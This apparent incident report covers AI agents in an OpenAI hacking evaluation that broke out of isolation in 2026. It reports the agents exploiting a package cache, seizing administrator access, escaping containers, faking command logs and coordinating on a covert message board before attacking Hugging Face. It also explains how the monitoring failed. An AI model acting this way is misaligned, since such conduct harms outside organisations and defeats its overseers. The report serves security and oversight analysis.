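# The July 2026 containment failure in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluation

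## The evaluation, the models and the test environment

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and attacked other organisations' computers. They reached the public internet on 8 July. On 9 July they took control of a publicly accessible application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own network on 19 July, found evidence on 20 July that its models had probably carried out the intrusion, and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to pass the test.

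Most of the detail comes from two documents published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which three outside researchers drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript holds one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's report, so the description of the test environment below relies largely on OpenAI's account.

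In both documents, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line and works on a task without step-by-step human direction. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from launch until the agent submits an answer or the run shuts down. Each run has a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop the code inside it from affecting anything outside. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs in parallel, many of which lasted days.

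### Why laboratories measure hacking ability

AI laboratories measure a model's hacking ability before release to help decide how tightly to guard it afterwards. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for models that could do severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the two relevant cybersecurity levels. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened systems that society depends on, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when someone first exploits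 it.

The rating affects how OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High, and it shipped the larger models in that family with classifiers that monitor output as it is generated and can stop it. It also limited the most sensitive cyber abilities to vetted defenders. For GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work at first only to a group of testers. If a test underestimated a model's abilities, OpenAI would release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. An overestimate would also do harm, because defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

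### ExploitGym

The test in July was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed it. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, and the companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

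*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from using it. An input that crashes a program shows that the program has a flaw. To control the program, an attacker has to work out how its memory is laid out, gain the power to read and then write that memory, and get past any defences. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an older Berkeley benchmark built from 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, the agent mainly has to produce an input that triggers a flaw, given a description and the source code. ExploitGym takes most of its tasks on ordinary programs from CyberGym and tests the next step, which is using the flaw. Because the two benchmarks overlap, the agents in July looked for CyberGym files too.

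Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 projects, among them the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. All the flaws are real, and the software's maintainers had fixed each one before it was added to the benchmark. OpenAI's incident report gives the total as 898, but its system card gives 869. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, the current public release contains only 869 of the tasks.

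For each task, the agent gets the program's source code and build instructions, the compiled program, a written description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. The testers hold back the official fix by default, because it would reveal the root cause and a real attacker might not have it. The vulnerable program runs on a separate target. The agent can send input to the target through a narrow entry point and can have a controller reset it to a clean state. The testers can individually turn on or off standard defences, such as shuffling the addresses at which a program keeps its code and data.

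An agent proves that it has succeeded by capturing a "flag", a secret value that the benchmark generates and stores where only code with privileges the agent should not have can read it. A correct flag is evidence that the agent broke in, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used. Old software tends to have several flaws, and some are easier to exploit than the assigned one. Wang and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if a second AI system, the judge, reads the record of the run and confirms that the agent used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, captured 210 flags and got credit for 120; Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, captured 226 and got credit for 157. On 58 runs that human experts had labelled, one judge model agreed with the experts every time and another agreed on 56.

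OpenAI's July runs seem to have had no such judge. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, OpenAI's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task, never checked which flaw the agent had used. Agents nevertheless received written instructions to use only the assigned flaw, with a warning that any other route would fail. The system card, dated 9 July, describes ExploitGym with the judge included, so the configuration behind OpenAI's published results may have differed from the one running that week.

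The scores of 157 and 120 come from runs with the standard defences off and a limit of two hours per task. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and none of the other models solved more than 15. In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line script that crashed only a debugging build of V8 and ended by running a program that it had no permission to run. The same attack failed with the defences on. Of the tasks they had solved, Claude Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 with the defences on, and GPT-5.5 on 21.

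These scores have since been surpassed. Claude Mythos Preview's 157 amounts to about 17 per cent of the benchmark, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 42.4 per cent for the model of that name, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The two results may have used different time limits or task lists, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 per cent on a related benchmark, ExploitBench, in the results that OpenAI published at launch, so that benchmark cannot measure any further improvement.

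One of the May findings is relevant to how OpenAI set up its July runs. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about thirty minutes, with roughly 15 tasks solved. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. A short test therefore underestimates a model that would keep solving tasks if given more time. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any its products offer. However, a good part of the benchmark probably can't be solved through the assigned flaw.

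### Running without the classifiers

A classifier here is a separate filter that checks what passes between user and model and blocks whatever looks like dangerous cyber work. ExploitGym tasks are requests for such work. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools in 88.2 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, the agent got an average of 4.4 valid requests through to the model and never moved past reconnaissance.

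With the filters on, the benchmark measures the filters. That result is useful, but it doesn't help in deciding how strong the filters need to be, and it shows little about what a user could do after getting around them. OpenAI's stated aim was to estimate maximal capability, and switching the classifiers off makes sense for that purpose. It is also normal practice. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic lift their filters for approved security research. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI without the cyber safeguards, as its report *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains.

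Turning off the filters does not remove any reluctance a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times on safety grounds in the May experiments, with the filters off. OpenAI (2026) described its models as running with reduced cyber refusals in its 21 July announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which laboratories train to comply with nearly any request.

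The July runs also lacked two other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the need to measure the models' capabilities is a weaker reason for omitting these. The first is the product's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task, which in OpenAI's coding product encourage it to stay within bounds. The second is "auto-review", in which another model inspects risky commands before they take effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the product's system prompt and surrounding software in place. An instruction to stay within bounds might lower a model's score somewhat, though OpenAI gives no figure for this. Even so, it seems the company could have kept the instruction and still learned most of what it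 wanted to know about how well the models exploit their assigned targets.

Without these layers, the models' own training, the security team's monitoring and the walls of the test environment had to do all the work.

### The test environment as OpenAI designed it

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in a shared research environment, called container-as-a-service, that also handled model training and other tests. Each run got its own container, a packaged slice of a computer with its own files and processes. An agent needs a working computer to build an exploit, so the container came with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software. The container was also meant to confine any code the agent ran. It had to keep runs apart as well, because OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

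The network boundary is the set of rules about which other machines a container can contact. OpenAI controlled it separately from the container, so the company could use the same kind of container for jobs with different needs. Some jobs had no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing or could install packages. In principle, the separation also improves security, because an agent that takes over its container still does not control the boundary.

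The hard part was software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. Agents need them constantly, and every download requires an outside connection. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues used a proxy that let agents reach only the public repositories for Ubuntu and Python packages and the tools for building V8. They cited general security and the risk of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Here, that would have meant looking up answers on the web.

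In principle, OpenAI's design was stricter because its containers did not contact public registries. They requested packages from a cache that OpenAI ran on its own machines using Artifactory, a commercial product from the software company JFrog. The cache fetched packages from outside, stored them and delivered them to the containers. It was meant to limit direct contact between an agent and the internet. It also made installation more reliable, since a stored copy remains available when a public registry is slow or down.

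The package cache needed internet access to fetch packages, so each sandbox was allowed to connect to a machine that could connect to the internet. Security engineers call this risk transitive access, meaning that a forbidden system can be reached through a permitted one. In July, OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated", and it later pointed out that ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access. Both descriptions held only while the cache did nothing for the agents except fetch packages. That changed on 8 July because the agents had found a zero-day vulnerability in the cache.

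The cache also weakened the separation between runs. Each container had its own files, but many containers shared the same cache. Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent that looked could see which packages other agents were fetching. Agents in separate sandboxes were also able to leave notes for one another in the cache, using only the permissions needed to install packages. Hundreds of agents came to work together through this unsanctioned channel, the message board.

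OpenAI configured some jobs with a web cache, called WebCache, for tasks that needed material from the web. The cache routed requests through central controls so that OpenAI could restrict where they went. ExploitGym apparently did not have it in July, since OpenAI described the network access in that test as limited to installing packages.

OpenAI also gave many research jobs the same login for the package cache so that agents could install packages. A single login is simple to distribute across a very large number of short-lived containers, but it is impossible to tell from the login alone which run was responsible for an action in the cache's records. OpenAI removed the login from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier compromise of the cache. The login was therefore present when the warning signs appeared, but had been removed by the time the main ExploitGym runs began on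 7 July.

OpenAI lists the risks it had in mind for the network controls as a group: unauthorised or uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little ability to see what a model did on the network and to attribute it. The list seems to describe an agent that strays. It omits an agent that attacks the control itself, even though ExploitGym tests attacks on software and the package cache was software the agents could reach. OpenAI attributes the balance it struck to its understanding of the threat at the time, but its own system card includes evidence of a more serious threat. In Irregular's results, published there, GPT-5.6 Sol found serious zero-days in widely used products, including a popular database system, and a commercial package server is the same general kind of target.

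### The two models

Wijk and colleagues estimate that an unreleased model OpenAI had built for internal research accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest model in a family that also includes the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI first gave the family to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. It rated Sol High in cybersecurity, below Critical. To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had Sol attack widely used, well-defended software with a large amount of computing power. Sol sustained research campaigns for several days and found credible memory flaws, but it did not produce a complete working attack of critical severity. OpenAI attributed the shortfall to judgement about which leads deserved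 more effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Sol could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

The evidence about Sol's conduct was more mixed than the evidence about its skill. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates were still low in absolute terms. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can handle. Sol tried to cheat so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR declined to treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Sol's tendency to cheat on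 long, difficult tasks was therefore documented before the July runs, in which it played the smaller part.

OpenAI has said less about the research model and never gave it a public name. Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, from OpenAI's description of it as a "highly-persistent internal model". In July OpenAI called it "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the August report, the two are comparable in scale, and OpenAI trained the research model to advance persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. Both traits are useful in ordinary work, since a persistent model finishes long jobs and a collaborative one can divide a large job among many copies of itself. OpenAI normally provides an official tool for such collaboration, but each agent in ExploitGym was supposed to work alone, so the model had no approved use for what it had learned about working with others.

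Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, and OpenAI says it never meant to release it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that OpenAI had built the model to display dangerous behaviour, as researchers sometimes do to study such behaviour. They did not investigate whether it had influenced public models indirectly, for example by producing training data for them. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training and use from their report to protect intellectual property. The outside investigators could not question the model and had to work from existing transcripts, because OpenAI had stopped running it by 25 July, and it encrypted the stored copies and barred its own researchers from using them.

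## Warnings between April and early July

Agents began misusing the package cache eleven weeks before the July breakout. OpenAI staff saw signs of this at least three times, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's August report, which ends with a dated table of events. OpenAI reconstructed many of these events afterwards, so a date in the table does not mean that anyone knew about the event that day.

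### Agents in training, April and May

The earliest entry is for 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the cache. This is the first case OpenAI knows of in which an agent left an arbitrary file there. OpenAI does not explain why the agents wrote the file or mention anyone noticing it. It may have found the file late, because its first public account, given on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference, began with events in May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates from that account.

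The next episodes happened during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make rewarded behavior more likely. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training an experimental model on 7 May. The next day, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it couldn't open the links because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent attacked the cache, one of the few tools it could reach. It tried server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the cache in the process.

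On 12 May another agent in training needed a protein database file that OpenAI had accidentally left out. It guessed that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the cache asking anyone who found the note to upload the file. The agent doubted that this would work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's companion post to the August report, quotes it reasoning that it could leave a note, "but likely no". From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, and the message board grew from there. The login that OpenAI gave research jobs for installing packages also let them write files, so the agents didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

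Also on 13 May, eight weeks before the July intrusion, an agent from the same training experiment looked for the same missing file. Its job had web access through WebCache, OpenAI's controlled route to the web. After searching public sources, the agent guessed that the task might have come from Hugging Face. It then searched there using a Hugging Face user's token, a login credential that was already exposed on the public internet.

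By 26 May, agents attacking the cache had used a request-forgery flaw and some information from the message board to make it contact outside machines for them. This was the first internet access through the cache. Less than two hours later, agents on an unrelated research job that had WebCache began writing to Hugging Face. They found six exposed user tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that relayed their web requests.

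OpenAI has no evidence connecting the Hugging Face activity of 26 May to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July. The two may well be unconnected, but the methods were similar. In both cases agents looked for exposed credentials, used them to write to other people's accounts, and sent traffic through an outside machine. OpenAI's table lists the first of these writes as logged through WebCache, so anyone who checked the logs could have found it.

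Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whom the team told. It is also unclear whether the internet access went through the package cache or WebCache. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody changed the cache as a result.

One team at OpenAI saw in late May that the models were reaching the open internet, but nothing in OpenAI's report shows that the team had identified the flaw that made this possible, or that anyone with authority over the training heard about the access. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence in concluding that OpenAI knew at the time that its models were exploiting a flaw. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke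 out* (Sabin, 2026) is closer to the evidence in stating that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

The agents gained wider access in June, and OpenAI reports no alarm until the end of the month. On 12 June agents made the cache send a request to its own internal interface, the first confirmed use of request forgery against an internal service. On 17 June they were exchanging messages in a second copy of the cache. OpenAI had begun training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, apparently the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The message board and the unintended internet access were available during its training, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded behaviour of this kind.

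### Administrator access and the alert of 27 June

The first serious compromise came on 26 June, during an ExploitGym evaluation. Early that day, agents were posting their request-forgery technique on the message board for others to copy. That evening they found a previously unknown authentication flaw. The cache failed to check a credential properly and gave administrator rights to an ordinary user, the shared "reader" login. "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" one agent wrote in its reasoning. Within half an hour, agents had created two administrator accounts that would remain after the run ended. They then installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the cache. OpenAI dates the first confirmed use of a plug-in to 29 June.

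Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from this period, from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access. That agent also found a message board where agents with different tasks were helping one another, and one of them seemed to be coordinating the rest. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) dates the theft of administrator credentials to 26 May, but OpenAI's report puts it a month later, and the article probably merged two events. The article also quotes Eric Wallace of OpenAI, who said the message board mattered because a model that has opened a door can leave it open for other agents.

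On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research environment. In a port sweep, a program tries many machines on a network to see which accept a connection, and intruders often start this way. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package cache as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents kept using the cache heavily for another week.

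OpenAI's monitoring caught much of the problem on 27 June. A tool detected the sweep, and people found where it came from and how the agents were using the cache. They missed the administrator accounts, but what they had found was serious enough to justify stopping the evaluation, and they let it continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges the monitoring inadequate, which is fair for the days of the Hugging Face intrusion but less so for 27 June.

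### What the responders could have known

OpenAI gives no reasons for the on-call advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff weighed the danger and accepted it or didn't see it.

There is a case for what the responders did. ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that would stop them. A responder would expect such a test to set off alarms, and many of those alarms are presumably harmless. The sweep was internal, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders saw traffic leaving the company. Stopping the evaluation might have lost days of computing. It was also a Saturday, so there may have been fewer people to consult.

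Even so, the responders' findings were enough to justify stopping at the time. ExploitGym tasks do not involve sweeping the research network. The message board showed that the sandboxes were no longer isolated from each other, and the use of the cache as a pivot showed that agents were also getting around the network boundary. Anyone who knew how the test was supposed to work could have drawn both conclusions that day.

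Finishing the evaluation was also less useful than it seemed, which was another reason to stop it. OpenAI had set it up to measure what one agent could do with its assigned flaw. Once agents traded techniques and credentials, the scores no longer measured this, at least for the agents using the board.

More evidence was available, because the agents had created their administrator accounts the evening before and had already downloaded a plug-in. Responders found traces of this kind of activity on 5 July, when they examined the cache during an outage. OpenAI does not say whether anyone examined it on 27 June. If someone had, they would probably have discovered that agents controlled a server with internet access, and done so before the first confirmed use of a plug-in to run commands. The responders might also have learned of the late-May sightings if the internal team had recorded them somewhere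 a responder would look.

They could not have known that the agents would find further unknown flaws in the cache, or that they would break into Hugging Face. Stopping this one evaluation would not have prevented the July attack by itself, because the flaws, the shared login and the message board would all have been there for the next agents. The main benefit would have been that a proper investigation could have begun eight days earlier, led by people who already knew about the message board.

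OpenAI now expects the teams it pages about an alert from its automated monitoring of chains of thought to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. The responders on 27 June had found evidence of both. The 30-minute rule might not have covered their alert, which came from a cybersecurity tool, but by the same standard they would have paused the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

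### The outage and the rebuild

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the cache unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders who were restoring the service noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings, and concluded that someone had gained administrator-level control of the cache. The agents had first gained that control nearly nine days earlier. Luck played a large part in the discovery, since agents that put less load on the server might have kept their access for longer.

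OpenAI took the cache offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt cache was online less than six hours after the incident was opened. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the part of the cache with the authentication flaw, and restricted the types of request agents could make. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the software. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had also paused some evaluations during the investigation.

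The repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt cache failed. OpenAI does not say who made them, but if agents did, some were still trying to get out during the repair. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

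The repair removed the agents' route to administrator rights. It closed the flaw and removed the login they had started from, and rebuilding the server deleted their accounts and plug-ins. The rebuild also deleted the old messages, though nobody had decided to shut down the message board. Axios and Willison both list the clearing of the board among OpenAI's countermeasures, but OpenAI calls it a side effect of the rebuild.

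Removing the shared login made it harder to become an administrator but did not stop agents from communicating, because the features that had made the cache useful to them remained. Sandboxes could still reach the cache, the cache could still contact the internet, and users' activity was still not hidden from one another. Agents could also still leave text in the cache, and on 8 July they did so without logging in.

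Blocking one vulnerable path also left any other flaws in the software unfixed. In a post on 28 July, Willison (2026) pointed to JFrog release notes that credit OpenAI with eight separate vulnerabilities. OpenAI may not have known about the others on 6 July, and it may have learned of some only because agents later exploited them. But the agents had just found an unknown flaw in a large commercial product, so it was reasonable to expect them to find more. It would have been safer to cut the sandboxes off from the cache until OpenAI understood what had happened, although this would have disrupted research that needed packages. OpenAI blocked access to the cache on 20 July, after the larger incident.

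In *What Happened: OpenAI and HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI patched and rebuilt the server in July but let the models continue training. He is right about the risk, because the research model had trained while a message board was available, and deleting the messages could not undo whatever it had learned from them. However, the people in charge on 5 July may not have recognized that risk. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

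### Whether hindsight was necessary

By early July, two groups of OpenAI staff had already seen the message board, the internal team in late May and the responders on 27 June. The company's difficulty was therefore more a failure to pass on information than a lack of it.

The way OpenAI classified these events probably contributed. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face incident "primarily as a security issue". It seems to have treated the July outage the same way. A security team finds out how an intruder got in and closes the gap, which OpenAI's team did within hours. Whether to keep training and testing a model that builds unauthorised channels is a separate question that also requires alignment researchers. OpenAI now plans a procedure that specifies which teams must take part in such cases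 and who can order a pause.

OpenAI concedes in its August report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it does not identify them. The phrase is fair for the April file and the mid-May notes. Nobody seems to have seen them at the time, partly because OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought concentrated on internal coding work rather than research jobs, and a stray file means little on its own. In late May and on 27 June, however, staff saw agents doing things that the design ruled out, so the phrase fits those signals poorly.

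Constantin's headline has OpenAI saying that the signals could have prevented the breach, which is a stronger claim than saying they could have led to an earlier response. The July rebuild makes prevention doubtful. OpenAI had clear evidence of a compromise then and responded quickly, but agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt cache coming online. An equally narrow repair in late May or June might have failed in the same way.

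Two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report of 29 September relayed in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The Times, which saw messages from the exchange, reported that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no additional security protocols followed. As the Times describes them, the emails concerned monitoring in general, so they would not have helped anyone interpret the port sweep of 27 June. The exchange does suggest that staff were under pressure to keep tests running.

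## How the isolation failed on 8 and 9 July

The agents got out through the rebuilt package cache, which came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI dates their first successful contact with an outside website to 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after cyber evaluations resumed. It reports no breakout from a container until 9 July, when an agent took over the virtual machine beneath its container.

Only some of the boundary's five parts failed. The escape ran in the opposite direction to the one a reader might expect, which is from the container to the machine below it and then out to the network. Some agents did take that route, and the network controls stopped the one that OpenAI describes trying it.

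| Layer | Purpose | What happened on 8 and 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Confine an agent's code to its own files and processes | Two agents broke out on 9 July |
| Parent virtual machine | Separate the container from the physical computer | The same two agents gained full control inside it; OpenAI reports no escape to the physical computer |
| Outbound network block | Refuse direct connections to the internet | It refused an agent that controlled its virtual machine |
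| Package cache | Fetch software packages for the sandboxes | It relayed agents' requests to outside websites |
| Separation between runs | Make each agent work alone | It failed on 8 July, when agents began leaving messages in the cache |

### The order of events

Early on 8 July, agents reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Developers report flaws in V8 there, and many ExploitGym tasks concern V8, so agents had an obvious reason to look. Agents also began trying to fetch material from Hugging Face through the cache that day. At 16:01 they left the first message in the rebuilt cache.

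OpenAI says agents first used the cache as a relay to arbitrary outside addresses at 08:46 on 9 July. Their access on 8 July may therefore have been narrower. It was still enough to do damage, because they had already run code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30. OpenAI does not describe the route they used before the general relay was working.

Also on 9 July, an agent running the internal research model on an ExploitGym task gained root access, the highest level of control, in its parent virtual machine. Later that night, another agent running the same model independently did the same. This second agent tried to reach the internet, but the outbound block stopped the connection. It then got out by exploiting the package cache.

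In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had exploited the cache and then moved from machine to machine inside the research environment until they reached one with internet access. According to the August report, they instead got out through the cache itself. Agents did attack OpenAI's internal machines, but OpenAI now treats those attacks as separate activity that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

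### The container and the virtual machine

A container shares the core of its operating system with the machine it runs on, so one flaw in that core, or in the software that manages containers, can let code escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, which makes it a stronger barrier. The two agents broke through the container barrier and took control of everything inside the virtual machine. OpenAI does not say what kind of flaw they used.

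Wijk and colleagues found that agents broke out of the container and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. This caused OpenAI a different problem from internet access, because an agent could then appear to run one command while running another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries of some kind. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

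The breakout did not get the second agent past the network controls, which were separate and worked as intended on 9 July. This is the best evidence in favour of OpenAI's design. If the blocked route had been the only one to the internet, the agent would have had to defeat the block as well.

### Transitive access through the cache

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection on 8 July, and still had none while agents were reading outside websites. But the sandboxes could connect to the package cache. According to IANS Research's report on OpenAI's Black Hat talk, the cache was the only system in the test environment with internet access.

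Even a routine package download through the cache contacts the internet indirectly. This is harmless as long as the cache's software correctly selects which outside addresses to contact.

A request-forgery flaw lets a user override that decision, and in the serious cases the server also sends back whatever it receives. The sandbox can then reach the internet through the cache despite the outbound block, because the rules allow the sandbox to connect to the cache and the cache to connect to the internet.

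Transitive access is easy to overlook because a list of permitted connections shows only which machines can connect directly. An attacker can also reach any machine at the end of a chain of permitted connections, if they can get each machine along the way to forward requests. Ordinary file servers don't forward requests to unknown machines, but a package cache is designed to fetch things for other machines, so an attacker only has to broaden what it fetches.

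The agents therefore did not need to take control of the cache to reach the internet. They had become its administrators in June, but OpenAI closed that route with a repair on 5 and 6 July. On 9 July agents obtained access tokens for anonymous users, valid for a year, and tried unsuccessfully to turn them into administrator rights. They did not regain those rights until 13 July, and until then they used the internet with the permissions of ordinary users or less.

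### Why one unknown flaw was enough

An agent that broke out of its container still had to defeat the outbound block to leave by the direct route. It could leave through the cache by exploiting a single flaw in one product, because the other layers of protection were not on that path.

OpenAI also had no effective barrier behind the cache. The cache relayed requests to a bug tracker, a web-testing service and a service that takes screenshots of websites. None of these is a package registry, so any limits OpenAI placed on the cache's own traffic evidently did not confine it to registries. A separate firewall that allowed traffic only to a short list of approved registries might have reduced the flaw to a minor problem. An agent could perhaps still have moved some data by uploading packages, since many registries accept them from the public.

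OpenAI describes the flaw as previously unknown, so patching could not have closed it in time. The agents could also make an enormous number of attempts. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is a single AI chip running for an hour. A human intruder probing a package server would rarely have anything close to that much computing available.

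It is still unclear which flaw the agents used on 8 July. JFrog's 27 July advisories include three request-forgery flaws fixed in that day's release, each in the handling of a different package format. Any of the three could be the one the agents used, but it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that neither company had confirmed which published flaws the models exploited. OpenAI's August report does not establish which flaw they used for the initial escape.

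JFrog rated all three flaws "medium". That seems reasonable for most customers, whose staff can already browse the web and who lose relatively little if the package server fetches a page for someone. For OpenAI, a flaw of this kind was a complete breach of the outer boundary. A security team that ordered its patches by the vendor's severity rating would have given these low priority.

The cache was also a weak point for files entering the sandboxes. Starting on 9 July, an agent exploited another previously unknown flaw to make the cache store a container image, the packaged file from which a container starts, under a false name. The agent wanted its assigned target to start from this rigged image instead of a trusted CyberGym one, which would have let the agent run any command on the target and pass its task. OpenAI confirmed that the false image got into the cache but found no evidence that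 any run loaded it. JFrog rated this flaw "medium" too.

### One cache for every run

The shared cache also undid the separation between runs. Wijk and colleagues report that agents noticed other agents' package downloads before any had tried to communicate. After that, leaving something for other agents to find was an easy next step.

The restrictions OpenAI imposed during the rebuild made this harder but did not stop it. In May and June, agents had put their notes in files. On 8 July they put them in folder names instead, which Willison notes needed no login. Another agent started a second board about five hours after the first, and this became the main board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July.

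flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole* argues that OpenAI wiped and rebuilt the server but left the insecure condition in place, since the models could still write to it. This is mostly right, though it is a little unfair to the repair. The agents had to find what Axios calls "a completely different mechanism", so OpenAI had apparently closed the old one. I would put the underlying problem more broadly than write permission.

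A cache records what its users request, so its contents change with use even if it accepts no uploads. Any user who can see those changes can read a message left in them. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) adds that blocking network traffic between two systems leaves open any storage area that both can write to.

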